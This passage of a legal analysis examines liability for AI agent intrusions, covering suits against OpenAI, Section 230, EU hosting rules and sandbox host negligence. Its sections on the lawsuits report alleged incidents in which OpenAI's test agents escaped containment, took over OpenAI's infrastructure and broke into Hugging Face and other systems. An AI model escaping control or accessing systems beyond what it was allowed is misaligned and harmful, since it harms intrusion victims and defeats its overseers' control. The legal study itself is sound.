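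OpenAI called the attack a serious incident and the lawsuit "completely without merit." If its section 502 theory fails, LASST can fall back on its argument that making outsiders bear the consequences of unsafe decisions is itself an unfair business practice. That claim doesn't require anyone at OpenAI to have known of the intrusion, but LASST would still need standing to bring it.

### Does running a dangerous agent "cause" the access?

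LASST's theory depends on the word "cause" in section 502. A person who starts a program that breaks into a computer has caused the access, even if that person didn't choose how the program got in. OpenAI built the agents, started them and gave them computing power. If it also knew that some of them were likely to intrude on somebody, LASST can argue that it knowingly caused the access.

The argument gets stronger as the number of runs grows. Suppose an agent has a one in a thousand chance of breaking into an outsider's system on each run, and the runs are independent. Over 5,000 runs, the chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3 percent. A company that knows these figures can hardly call the first intrusion a surprise. American tort law often treats people as intending a result they know is substantially certain to follow.

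But the same reasoning would turn many ordinary accidents into intentional wrongs. A firm building a long tunnel may be nearly certain that someone will be hurt, and a large delivery company knows its drivers will hit pedestrians. The American Law Institute's restatement of tort law therefore advises courts to limit the substantial-certainty rule to harm to a particular victim, or to someone in a small class of people in a localised area. The operator of a price-collecting agent knows only that some website somewhere may be harmed.

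The objection is stronger because the restatement concerns torts, while section 502 is a criminal statute. Courts are supposed to give a criminal statute the same meaning in a civil case as in a prosecution. If knowing that agents sometimes intrude were enough for LASST, it could also be enough to convict a small developer whose buggy script accidentally accessed a private server. Congress drew a similar line when it barred CFAA suits over negligent software design. Lawmakers who wanted to punish careless development could do so explicitly and set penalties suited to carelessness.

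*Law at the Speed of AI* argues that, because of published incidents, a deployer "knows or ought to know" that agents may take unauthorised actions, so their unpredictability is part of the foreseeable risk. That is persuasive in negligence, where it is enough that the defendant ought to have known. But a hacking statute requires actual knowledge, which the general reputation of agents doesn't establish.

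A narrower version of LASST's argument avoids most of these difficulties. It would apply only when people at the company knew that particular agents were entering outsiders' systems by a particular route, and let them continue or restarted them without closing that route. This would cover an operator that read the hotel chain's complaint and kept the script running, but not the developer whose script went astray once. It might cover OpenAI if its records show that staff had this knowledge from the earlier escapes. It would also apply more easily to OpenAI's later tests than to the July attack, because the company can no longer claim that it doesn't know what its agents may do.

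### *People v. OpenAI*

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation in the same court on 16 November 2026. The title page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision, but not section 502. The state can therefore win without proving that anyone at OpenAI knowingly caused a break-in.

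Part of the complaint alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards and failing to follow its own policies. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) adds that these policies included continuous monitoring under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. A misleading assurance can violate the Unfair Competition Law even if the speaker did not intend an attack.

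The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. The complaint does not treat all 80 as attacks on outsiders. One incident it describes was the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The figure is therefore better evidence of poor containment than of 80 intrusions.

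The complaint makes a more cautious claim about what OpenAI knew than LASST's does. It alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources. Ignoring a sign may be wilful blindness, but missing one is at most careless. The state also reports OpenAI's claim that it learned from Hugging Face, days after the attack, that it had lost control. According to OpenAI's own timeline, a security alert led staff to the agents. In both accounts, OpenAI made the discovery after the attack had ended.

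A **public nuisance** is an interference with rights that a whole community or a considerable number of people share, such as the right to use a road or breathe clean air. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous, even though they had not intended to poison anyone. The court made them pay towards removing it. California can argue by analogy that OpenAI knew its untethered agents were dangerous and released them onto a network that everyone uses.

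OpenAI's best answer is that breaking into one company's servers violates that company's rights, not the public's. Some courts have also resisted expanding public nuisance law. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. California will reply that OpenAI's agents also reached government databases and widely used public websites, and that the testing continues. A flood of requests at a single hotel chain would be a much weaker basis for a nuisance claim.

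The state wants orders to stop the alleged practices and abate the nuisance, restitution of money improperly obtained, the surrender of profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total penalties would depend on what counts as one violation. The two defendants would owe a combined $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control, or $88 million if it counted 17,600 separate actions against Hugging Face. California courts have some discretion over how to count violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), an appeals court counted individual misleading communications about pelvic implants as violations and upheld about $302 million in penalties.

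*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, objected that the suit singles out the company over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. That is a fair complaint about selective enforcement, but it weakens any argument that the problem was unforeseeable. Pusateri also said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office, but the state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages.

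Bonta defended the suit in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Neither California's case nor LASST's had produced a publicly reported ruling by then.

Neither case would compensate Hugging Face for its main losses. Civil penalties go to public funds, and restitution returns money that a defendant took from people, so it would not cover the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. To recover that cost, Hugging Face would have to bring its own claim.

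## Is a sandbox host protected in the way web hosts are?

A sandbox host has a good claim to the protection web hosts get when the complaint is about a file it stores, but a weaker claim when the complaint is about what a program did while running. This difference may matter less than it seems in the United States, where a host is seldom liable for a customer's wrong merely because it failed to stop the customer's program.

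Lawmakers wrote the main liability protections for companies that carry or store other people's words and pictures. Most are safe harbours, which shield a company only if it meets set conditions. Courts have not settled how any of these protections applies to a hosted sandbox.

| Rule | Activity it protects | Claims it covers | Effect of learning about the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 230 (US, 1996) | Providing or using a computer service that carries someone else's information | Most civil claims, but not intellectual property, federal crimes, or some privacy and trafficking claims | Protection continues |
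| Section 512 (US, 1998) | Storing or transmitting users' material, among other things | Copyright only | A host that stores the material must promptly remove it |
| Digital Services Act, mere conduit (EU, 2022) | Transmitting a customer's information or providing network access | Liability for that information | Protection continues |
| Digital Services Act, hosting (EU, 2022) | Storing a customer's information at its request | Liability for that information | The host must quickly remove the information or block access to it |

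The Digital Services Act also protects caching, which means keeping temporary copies to speed up delivery. Running a customer's program is plainly something else.

### Stored code under Section 230

Section 230, part of the Communications Decency Act, forbids courts to treat the provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the "publisher or speaker of any information provided by another information content provider." According to the Congressional Research Service's overview, *Section 230* (2024), courts allow this defence only if the defendant provides or uses such a service, the claim treats the defendant as a publisher or speaker, and the claim arises from someone else's information.

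A sandbox host should easily count as an interactive computer service. The definition includes any system that "provides or enables computer access by multiple users to a computer server", and courts have applied it to broadband companies, web hosts and private servers.

The script in the hotel example also came from someone else. An information content provider is anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The host wrote none of the script, so this is true whether a court attributes the script to the operator, the model vendor or both. The hotel chain might argue that no person provided the script because a model wrote it, but the operator set the agent to work and is at least partly responsible for the result. A host that also supplied the model would be in a worse position, because the harmful code would be partly its own creation.

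Courts have generally accepted that a program can be information. In *Green v. America Online* (2003), an AOL user sent another user a program that disrupted the recipient's computer, and the Third Circuit Court of Appeals held that Section 230 protected AOL. NIST, the US standards agency, concluded that web hosts in that circuit are protected if a customer's site spreads malware without the host's knowledge. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 protected Apple from claims over a malicious program in its App Store. The barred claims included one under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, according to internetcases, a blog on internet law, so Section 230 can defeat a civil hacking claim against a host.

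The Second Circuit, which covers New York, left the question open in *U.S. v. EZ Lynk* (2025). The case concerned a system that lets drivers download software to reprogram their cars, including "delete tunes" that defeat emissions controls. The court assumed that the tunes were information but refused to dismiss the government's case. The government alleged that EZ Lynk had worked with makers of delete tunes before launch and ran a Facebook group with one of them. If true, these allegations suggested that EZ Lynk had materially contributed to what made the software unlawful.

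Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, objects in *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (2026) that every app store works with developers to make their programs compatible. Sandbox hosts do the same when they publish software kits and ready-made templates for agents. A host probably wouldn't lose its defence by offering a general template, but it might if it designed one with a customer to get past websites' traffic limits.

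A web host could ignore a complaint about stored malware and still be protected. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown AOL user posted advertisements for T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number for orders. Zeran complained and AOL removed the first advertisement, but a similar one appeared. The Fourth Circuit rejected Zeran's negligence claim because liability after notice would encourage services to suppress speech. Other federal appeals courts have largely followed the decision, though Justice Clarence Thomas has questioned whether Congress meant to protect companies that know of the harm.

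A host takes on more legal risk by promising to act than by staying silent. In *Barnes v. Yahoo!* (2009), the Ninth Circuit allowed a claim that Yahoo had promised to remove a third party's material and then failed to do so. If a host's support staff told the hotel chain that they would shut the script down and then forgot, the chain could cite that case.

### Running code under Section 230

In *Green* and *Diep*, the defendant delivered a program that did its damage on the recipient's device. A sandbox host runs the program on its own machines, and the traffic that floods the hotel chain's server leaves through the host's connection. The chain can therefore argue that its claim has nothing to do with publishing, because the script could do harm without anyone reading it and the chain wants the host to stop supplying computing power.

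In *G.G. v. Salesforce* (2023), the Seventh Circuit let a sex-trafficking claim proceed against Salesforce, which had sold business software to a website allegedly involved in the trafficking. The claim depended on the support Salesforce gave its client, not on publishing any particular content. Some courts have drawn a similar line for home-rental sites. In September 2025, a federal court in New Orleans upheld a rule requiring Airbnb to verify rentals because the rule regulated its work as a paid booking agent, not its publication of listings. A sandbox host that charges for each second of running time likewise sells more than publication.

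The host can reply that web hosts have always run their customers' code. An online shop, for example, runs a program on its host's machine whenever someone places an order, and courts still treat web hosts as protected services. The host could add that a duty to stop harmful programs would force it to monitor customers. That argument helped Airbnb in August 2025, when a federal court in Nevada accepted its Section 230 challenge to a county rule requiring it to monitor and remove listings.

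On the flooded server, the hotel chain has the better argument, since running the program is both the service the host sells and the direct source of the harm. But under the courts' current approach, hosts could lose protection for being either too passive or too involved. In a Rhode Island case in 2025, a federal court refused to protect a service for anonymous police tips partly because it was too passive to be a publisher. Goldman calls the ruling clearly wrong, since leaving material up is also a publisher's decision and the statute expressly covers internet access providers. On the court's reasoning, a sandbox host that never reads customers' code could lose its defence, and one that works closely with customers could lose it under *EZ Lynk*.

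Section 230 may also not protect a host from claims about its own design choices, such as leaving outbound access open by default. Massachusetts' highest court allowed claims of this kind about Instagram's features in April 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*.

Even a good Section 230 defence now costs more to establish in the western states. On 10 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *California v. Meta* that Section 230 is a defence to liability, not an immunity from being sued. A company that fails to get a case dismissed under Section 230 must therefore usually litigate the rest of the case before it can appeal. More than 3,000 suits against social media companies can now proceed, according to Masnick and Beadon's *Section 230 stories*, a collection of Techdirt posts.

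### Why the model vendor's claim is weaker

Section 230 is harder for the model vendor to invoke than for the host, because the vendor's own product wrote the script. Chris Cox, the former congressman who co-wrote Section 230, agrees that it doesn't cover a company whose chatbot creates the content, according to *Reason*. The vendor could still argue that the model merely followed the operator's request and drew on text that other people wrote. *Operational Agency* (2026), a paper on fault in AI systems, regards the question as contested because Congress was concerned with hosting other people's content, not generating it.

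The rulings so far point against vendors. On 24 March 2026, a federal judge in northern California decided two cases about Chinese stock scams advertised on Facebook, *Bouck v. Meta* and *Suddeth v. Meta*. The *Bouck* plaintiffs alleged that Meta's generative AI tools had helped the advertiser write and polish its ads, and the judge held that Section 230 did not protect Meta from that claim. The *Suddeth* plaintiffs alleged only that Facebook's algorithm had spread the ads, and the judge dismissed their case under Section 230. The *Bouck* plaintiffs later lost anyway, according to *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) on Eric Goldman's blog.

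A vendor whose model writes a whole script from one sentence of instructions has contributed more than Meta did by improving an advertiser's copy. *Defamation by chatbot*, an article in the legal newspaper Daily Journal, reported that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to generative AI's output. Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI did not plead Section 230 as a defence when sued over its chatbot. Lawyers at Munger, Tolles & Olson noted in July 2026 that judges had become more reluctant to apply Section 230 early in such cases.

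An operator would have similar trouble, since it chose the model, wrote the agent's instructions and launched the script. But Modal's customer in the July attack on Hugging Face had an application that ran code from strangers. It could argue that it was a service that gave other people access to a server, and that the harmful code came from OpenAI's agents. It would still have to persuade a court that running that code was a form of publishing.

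The No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in 2023, would have removed Section 230's protection from claims involving a service's "use or provision of generative artificial intelligence". In December 2023, Senator Ted Cruz blocked an attempt to pass the bill without a recorded vote, and it died when that Congress ended. It would clearly have covered a model vendor. A host that only ran a script the model wrote could have argued that it neither used nor provided generative AI, much as it could argue about the word "used" in California's AB 316.

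### What the copyright safe harbour leaves out

Section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, protects service providers only against copyright claims, so it would not help with a flooded server, a stolen password or a deleted database. It could matter if the travel agency's agent copied the hotel chain's photographs as well as its prices. American law allows statutory damages of at least $750 for each infringed work, so copying 200 photographs registered as separate works could lead to an award of $150,000 or more.

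A host that stores infringing files at a customer's direction qualifies for protection if it does not know of the infringement, removes the files promptly after a proper notice, and has a policy of terminating repeat infringers. It also must not profit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. Section 512 does not require it to monitor its customers. But the notice system depends on files staying in place long enough for someone to complain. A sandbox may last only minutes, so a notice might arrive after the files are gone. The host's policy on repeat infringers would then matter more.

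Section 512 fits the copying less well. The script copies the photographs from the chain's website before the sandbox stores them, and a court might find that the chain's claim arises from running the script rather than storing the photographs. But the host may not need the safe harbour. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), the Second Circuit held that customers who used a cable company's remote video recorder made the copies themselves, although the company owned the machines. By that reasoning, the operator copies the photographs, not the host.

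### Is harmful computation "information" under the Digital Services Act?

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to hosts that serve customers in the EU, wherever the hosts are based. It defines hosting as storing information that a customer (a "recipient of the service") provides, at the customer's request. Its recitals give cloud computing as an example of hosting, so the protection is not meant only for websites and file lockers.

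The operator's script is information that a recipient provided, and the host stores it at the operator's request. The Act may not cover the flood, though, because it protects a host from liability for the stored information, and the hotel chain could say that its loss came from the host's processor and network connection. The host would reply that the Act also refers to a host's knowledge of "illegal activity", which suggests that the protection extends beyond the content of a file. It would add that the recital had little reason to mention cloud computing if protection ended whenever a customer used the computer. The EU's Court of Justice has not decided the point, but the host's reading fits the recital better than the equivalent American argument fits the word "publisher".

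The host might do better to claim that it was a mere conduit for the outgoing requests, because that protection applies even if the host knows of the harm. A conduit must not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or modify its contents. The operator's script starts the requests and chooses their recipients, and a host that only forwards the traffic does not select or modify the contents. E2B's option to alter a customer's outgoing requests fits the rule less easily. A court might also regard the network connection as a minor part of a service whose main purpose is running programs.

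If the hosting rule applies, the host keeps its protection until it has actual knowledge of illegal activity or content. For a damages claim, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. The host must then act quickly. The Act forbids member states from imposing a general duty to monitor customers, and a host does not lose protection merely because it investigates voluntarily. This reduces the incentive not to look, although a host that finds something illegal must act on it.

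Hosting companies must also provide an electronic way to report illegal content. A report gives a host actual knowledge if a diligent host could identify the illegality from it without a detailed legal examination. The hotel chain would probably know only an internet address and the times of the requests. If the host could match these to one sandbox in its connection logs, the report would be enough to identify the source. But the host could still question whether the flood was illegal. Accidentally sending too many requests with a price-collecting script may not be a crime, and whether it is a civil wrong may depend on national rules about lost profits. The illegality would be much clearer in a report of a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

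If the hotel chain's report was good enough and arrived after the first day, and the host did nothing, the host would lose protection for roughly the second day's $250,000. It would not automatically owe the money, because the Act only defines when a host cannot be liable, and national law determines whether an unprotected host is. French law, which makes people pay for any damage their fault causes, would help the chain more than German law, which generally does not compensate for lost profits alone when the harm was merely careless. The Act also lets courts order a host to end an infringement even while it is protected from damages, so the chain's quickest legal remedy might be an urgent order to stop the sandbox.

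### Liability for a customer's wrong when no shield applies

An American host without the legal protection web hosts have may still avoid liability, because secondary liability normally requires more than knowing about another's wrong and failing to stop it. The Supreme Court has decided two important cases on this.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of Nawras Alassaf, who died in the Islamic State's 2017 attack on an Istanbul nightclub, sued Facebook, Google and Twitter for aiding and abetting terrorism. They argued that the companies knew the group used their platforms and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim without relying on Section 230. Aiding and abetting requires "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in the wrong, and the companies had treated the Islamic State like any of their billions of users. The Court also found that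 a communications provider has no general duty to cut off customers it discovers are using its service for illegal purposes.

A host that received the hotel chain's report and left the sandbox running could rely on the same reasoning. It gave the operator the same service as everyone else, and ignoring an email does little to show that it took part in a wrong. The chain would first have to identify a wrong by the operator or the requester, not the agent, that the host had aided. If the operator and requester were merely careless, or owed the chain no duty under the financial-loss rule, there might be no such wrong.

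The hotel chain could distinguish *Taamneh* because its report would identify the sandbox doing the damage, whereas the families could not connect the companies' services with the nightclub attack. The Court accepted that closer and more active help requires less proof of intent. *Taamneh* also interpreted a federal terrorism statute, so it does not control state tort law. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), a California appeals court accepted that ordinary banking services can amount to substantial assistance if the bank actually knows that they are helping a customer commit a specific wrong. If a California host learned from a report that its customer was deliberately attacking someone, it would run a real risk of liability by continuing to serve that customer. If it also moved the sandbox to a new internet address after the victim blocked the old one, it would probably be liable.

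*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, is even more favourable to providers, but it applies only to copyright. Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent it 163,148 notices about subscribers who appeared to be sharing music illegally. Cox disconnected only 32 subscribers for infringement but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox responded that its system of warnings and suspensions had stopped 98 percent of the infringement identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

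The Supreme Court overturned the verdict. According to the opinion (reproduced on FindLaw), a provider is liable for contributing to users' infringement only if it intended its service to be used to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or sold a service tailored to it. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the majority seemingly rejected the lower courts' older test, under which a provider was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

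A sandbox host that ignored a notice about the copied photographs would therefore probably not be liable under *Cox*. Sandboxes have many lawful uses, and leaving one running doesn't encourage anyone to infringe. A host that advertised its sandboxes as a way to copy paid databases without detection would lose that defence. The ruling also weakens the incentive to comply with Section 512, since a host that isn't liable gains little from a safe harbour. Justice Sonia Sotomayor made this objection in a separate opinion. She agreed that Cox should win, because it had not intended to help infringers, but would have kept aiding and abetting as a possible basis for liability.

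*Cox* leaves in place another copyright rule, also called vicarious liability, which applies to someone who profits directly from infringement and could have supervised the infringer, even if they didn't know about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains that the Fourth Circuit rejected this claim against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online. A sandbox host that bills by the second earns more the longer an infringing script runs, and it can shut the script down. The host could answer that it charges the same rate for lawful work, and that courts usually look for evidence that the infringement itself attracted customers. The claim still fits a sandbox host better than it fitted Cox.

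### Should sandbox hosts have full immunity?

Supporters of strong immunity argue that the threat of litigation harms even companies that would eventually win. Mike Masnick of Techdirt regards early dismissal as Section 230's most valuable feature, because the injured party can still sue whoever broke the law. He quotes a Ninth Circuit judge's warning that websites could otherwise face "death by ten thousand duck-bites." The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, makes a similar case in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026), and sees the August ruling as a threat to small services and internet users as well as to Meta.

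The argument is persuasive for sandboxes. A host that sees heavy traffic to one server may be seeing an attack, or a company testing how much traffic its own server can handle. If hosts had to pay for wrong guesses, they might ban load testing and security research. They would also have reason to inspect confidential code and to suspend customers because of a competitor's false complaint. Notices can arrive in enormous numbers, as they did at Cox, and a host with a billion sandboxes could not have a person examine each notice.

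The case for immunity is weaker where the harm comes from operating a machine and has little to do with speech. Zeran lost partly because the court feared that AOL would remove lawful opinions to avoid liability. Stopping a script that has flooded a booking server for a day doesn't suppress anyone's opinions. The host also knows who holds the account, which the hotel chain may not know, and it may be the only company able to stop the program before the operator wakes up. If the operator is anonymous or bankrupt and the host is immune, the chain gets no compensation.

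American hosts already have most of the protection they need. *Taamneh* and *Cox* defeat most claims that a host should have policed its customers, and the financial-loss rule defeats many others. Full immunity would mainly benefit hosts that ignored a specific, credible report, and their case for protection is poor. A rule like the EU's, which protects hosts until they receive such a report, matches what a host can reasonably know.

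That rule would need adjusting for running programs, because the harm can be done before anyone assesses the complaint, and shutting down the wrong sandbox can destroy an innocent customer's work. The host could instead block the sandbox's connection to the reported address while it investigated, so that the travel agency's agent could keep collecting prices from every other hotel.

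## When is the sandbox host itself at fault?

A sandbox host is most clearly at fault when its isolation fails and one customer's program harms another customer. The host is hardest to blame when the isolation works and a program harms a stranger, as happened to Hugging Face and the hotel chain. Claims about unsafe default settings and ignored complaints fall in between. All these claims rest on the host's own carelessness, so the claimant need not show that the host knowingly helped a customer do wrong. The legal shields for web hosts may still block some of them.

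### When must a company protect strangers?

American tort law generally doesn't require anyone to control other people's behaviour or protect strangers from it. Businesses invoke this rule even for crimes on their own premises. After a man fatally shot a twenty-year-old at a Virginia truck stop in 2017, its operator argued in *Mobley v. Pilot Travel Centers, LLC* that it had no duty to protect the victim from an unforeseeable crime.

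The rule has exceptions. People who create a danger must take reasonable care to keep it from hurting others, and a company that volunteers to protect someone may be liable if it does so carelessly. A special relationship, such as a school's with its pupils, can also create a duty. Under the American Law Institute's second restatement of tort law, people who let others use their property must also take reasonable care to stop those users from physically endangering or deliberately harming anyone else, but only if they are present, can control the users and should know that control is needed.

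A claimant will therefore try to show that the host created the danger, and the host will answer that it only failed to stop someone else. *Jane Doe No. 1 v. Uber* (2022) favors the host. Men posing as Uber drivers had assaulted three women, who argued that Uber's business had made the crimes possible. A California appeals court held that Uber had no duty to protect them, because such crimes were not a necessary part of its business. Harmful programs are not a necessary part of renting out sandboxes either, but customers rent them largely because they don't know what a program will do.

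California courts look for four features in a special relationship: the claimant depends on the defendant, the defendant has control, the group the defendant must protect is limited, and the defendant benefits from the relationship. In October 2024 a federal court found all four in a claim against Accellion, which provided organisations with a file-transfer product, according to Inside Class Actions' *California Federal Court Finds Plaintiffs Plausibly Alleged That Cloud Solution Company Owed* (2024). People whose personal information had leaked could "not have protected themselves through their own vigilance." The group was limited to people whose data had passed through the product, even though nobody yet knew exactly who they were.

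The hotel chain fits this test poorly. It has no files on the host's machines, it can itself block the sandbox's address, and its site is one of millions that a sandbox could contact.

### *In re Capital One*

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a former Amazon engineer, copied data that the bank Capital One kept on AWS. The data covered about 106 million people in the United States and Canada, most of whom had applied for credit cards. The people affected sued the bank and also Amazon, with which they had no direct dealings.

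Capital One had misconfigured a firewall on its rented servers. Thompson used the firewall to send a request to an internal AWS service that issues temporary credentials. The request seemed to come from inside the bank's system, so the service issued credentials that opened the bank's storage. She used them to list the folders and copy their contents. The credentials also decrypted the files, so encryption did not protect them. Security engineers call this kind of attack server-side request forgery.

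Amazon's defence after the Capital One hack closely resembled Modal's after the July attack on Hugging Face. *Capital One Hack* (Ramel, 2019) quotes a spokesperson as saying that AWS "was not compromised in any way and functioned as designed." That is a good answer to a claim that the isolation failed, but it does not answer a claim that the design was unsafe.

The claimants blamed the design of Amazon's service. *Edmondson et al v. Capital One Financial Corporation et al* (2021), a later complaint by five of the class representatives, sets out the theory in detail. It alleges that speakers at security conferences had described the weakness year after year, and that Google and Microsoft had built protection against it into their clouds while Amazon had not. The claimants also relied on Cloud Custodian, a security tool that Amazon and the bank had promoted together as a way to find and fix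 flaws automatically. On this theory, Amazon was at fault for leaving a known weakness in its own service and for giving false reassurance about it.

Amazon could answer that the bank had configured the firewall and given the stolen credentials more access than they needed. But the FBI alleged that Thompson had targeted more than 30 other organisations (The D&O Diary, *Is Amazon Liable for the Capital One Hack?*, 2019). If many customers made similar mistakes, the service was probably too easy to misconfigure. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren made a related argument when they asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate whether Amazon's failure to protect its services was an unfair business practice (Senator Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden and Warren to FTC*).

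On 18 September 2020 a federal court in Virginia let much of the case continue, including negligence, unjust enrichment and contract claims under the laws of six states, some only in part, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2020). At that stage a judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. Capital One asked the judge to reconsider, arguing that Virginia's negligence law had so far covered only physical injury, and Amazon joined the request, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Joins Capital One to Question Court's Cloud Hack Ruling* (2020).

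The judge refused, but later decided that Virginia law governed all the negligence claims and referred two questions about Capital One to the state's supreme court. The questions, reproduced in Consumer Privacy World's *Breaking News in Capital One Data Breach Litigation* (2021), were whether the financial-loss rule barred the claims and, if not, whether the bank had a duty in tort to protect people's personal information. The state court declined to answer.

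Amazon then asked for judgment without a trial. The request was still undecided when the parties agreed to settle in December 2021, according to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order and Judgment Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2022). The $190 million settlement released both companies from further claims. Moore & Van Allen's *Capital One Reaches $190 Million Settlement* describes the bank as paying. Violation Tracker, a database of corporate penalties, attributes half to Amazon, but only as an assumption, because the companies did not disclose the split. No court found that Amazon had been careless, so the case shows that such a claim can survive early dismissal and be expensive to defend, but not that it can win.

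In November 2019 Amazon introduced a version of its credentials service that protects against this kind of attack. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a claimant can't use a later repair to prove negligence, but can use it to show that a safer design was feasible if the defendant disputes that. Sandbox hosts can therefore tighten their defaults after the July attack without conceding that they had been careless.

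Other courts have let similar claims proceed against companies that handled data for somebody else's customers. In October 2020 a Maryland judge refused to dismiss five of six test claims against an IT company over the Marriott hotel breach, according to Mealey's. In March 2026 a California judge let students and teachers sue Movate, a contractor to the school software company PowerSchool, for negligence and negligent supervision, according to Bloomberg Law's *Movate Stuck With Claims Over Massive Powerschool Data Breach* (2026). In all these cases the defendant's work gave it some responsibility for systems that held the claimants' data, so the rulings offer much less help to an outsider when a program attacks the outsider's own server.

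### When isolation fails

Suppose the travel agency's script had escaped its sandbox and copied a payroll company's files from the same machine. The payroll company would claim against the host under their contract, subject to any liability cap, and for negligence where state law allowed. The people whose bank details leaked, who work for the payroll company's clients, never agreed to a cap. They resemble the claimants in *Accellion* and would have the strongest negligence claim against a host.

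Hosts' documentation gives a fair idea of what reasonable care involves. E2B isolates each session, publishes the source code of its sandbox software, and offers customers a penetration test report, which records how hired testers tried to break in. Modal has completed a SOC 2 Type II audit, in which an outside auditor checks over a period of months whether a company's security controls work. Such an audit is useful evidence of care, but it doesn't prove that the host fixed a particular flaw in time.

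The host's best defence would be that nobody knew of the flaw, but this fails if the flaw had been public for some time. In 2021 researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks found a way to break out of a container on Microsoft's Azure cloud and take control of other customers' containers. They got out through a flaw that had been public since 2019, in software Microsoft had not updated. Microsoft reported no sign that anyone had used the method to reach customers' data. If an attacker had, Microsoft would have struggled to explain why it had left a public flaw unfixed for two years.

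People in the EU have a more direct claim when personal data leaks. Under Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), they can sue a company that processes data on another's behalf, as hosts ordinarily do, if it broke its obligations under the regulation, which include adequate security. They don't need a contract with the host or a physical injury. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a successful hack does not in itself prove inadequate security, though the organisation responsible for the data in that case had to prove that its measures were appropriate. The GDPR would not help the hotel chain, which lost bookings but no personal data.

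### Unsafe defaults

Most customers keep the settings they are given, so a default affects many more people than an option. In the lawsuits over the data breach at Snowflake, a cloud data company, the claimants allege that thieves could not have taken data from at least 165 organisations if Snowflake's clients had used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, according to Bloomberg Law's *Snowflake Fails to Defeat Consumer Class Action Over Data Breach* (2025). Snowflake would naturally blame clients who had left it off, but the claimants also argue that its "shared responsibility" model makes it jointly responsible for security, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana's *Snowflake, Data Security Breach Litigation*. Hosts publish such models mainly to set out customers' duties, but the claimants are using this one as evidence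 of Snowflake's.

In October 2025 the Montana court largely refused to dismiss the claims against Snowflake, including negligence claims by parents and students in Los Angeles (Bloomberg Law, *Snowflake Loses Two More Bids to Dismiss Data Breach Plaintiffs*, 2025). The court had not decided whether Snowflake was at fault.

A claimant would compare one sandbox host's defaults with another's. Modal requires authentication for incoming traffic unless the customer turns it off. E2B lets customers require a token on a sandbox's public web addresses, which suggests that the addresses are open by default. If a stranger took over an E2B sandbox through an open address, the claimant could point to Modal's setting as a safer and evidently practical design. E2B would answer that its customer chose to run a program that accepted requests from the internet.

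Comparison with other hosts helps a host more on outbound access, because most hosts leave it open by default. Industry custom is good evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied them. The hotel chain could argue that sandbox hosts have likewise been slow to adopt a cheap precaution.

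A default limit on how often a sandbox may contact a single site would have stopped the flood without cutting the agent off from the hotels' sites it needed, as closing outbound access would have done. Customers who wanted to test their own servers could ask the host to lift the limit. Cloud hosts have long had a comparable rule for email. AWS restricts virtual servers from sending through the standard port for mail delivery, largely to prevent spam, and lifts the restriction on request. That rule protects strangers with little inconvenience to customers, so a court might ask why sandboxes have no equivalent for web requests.

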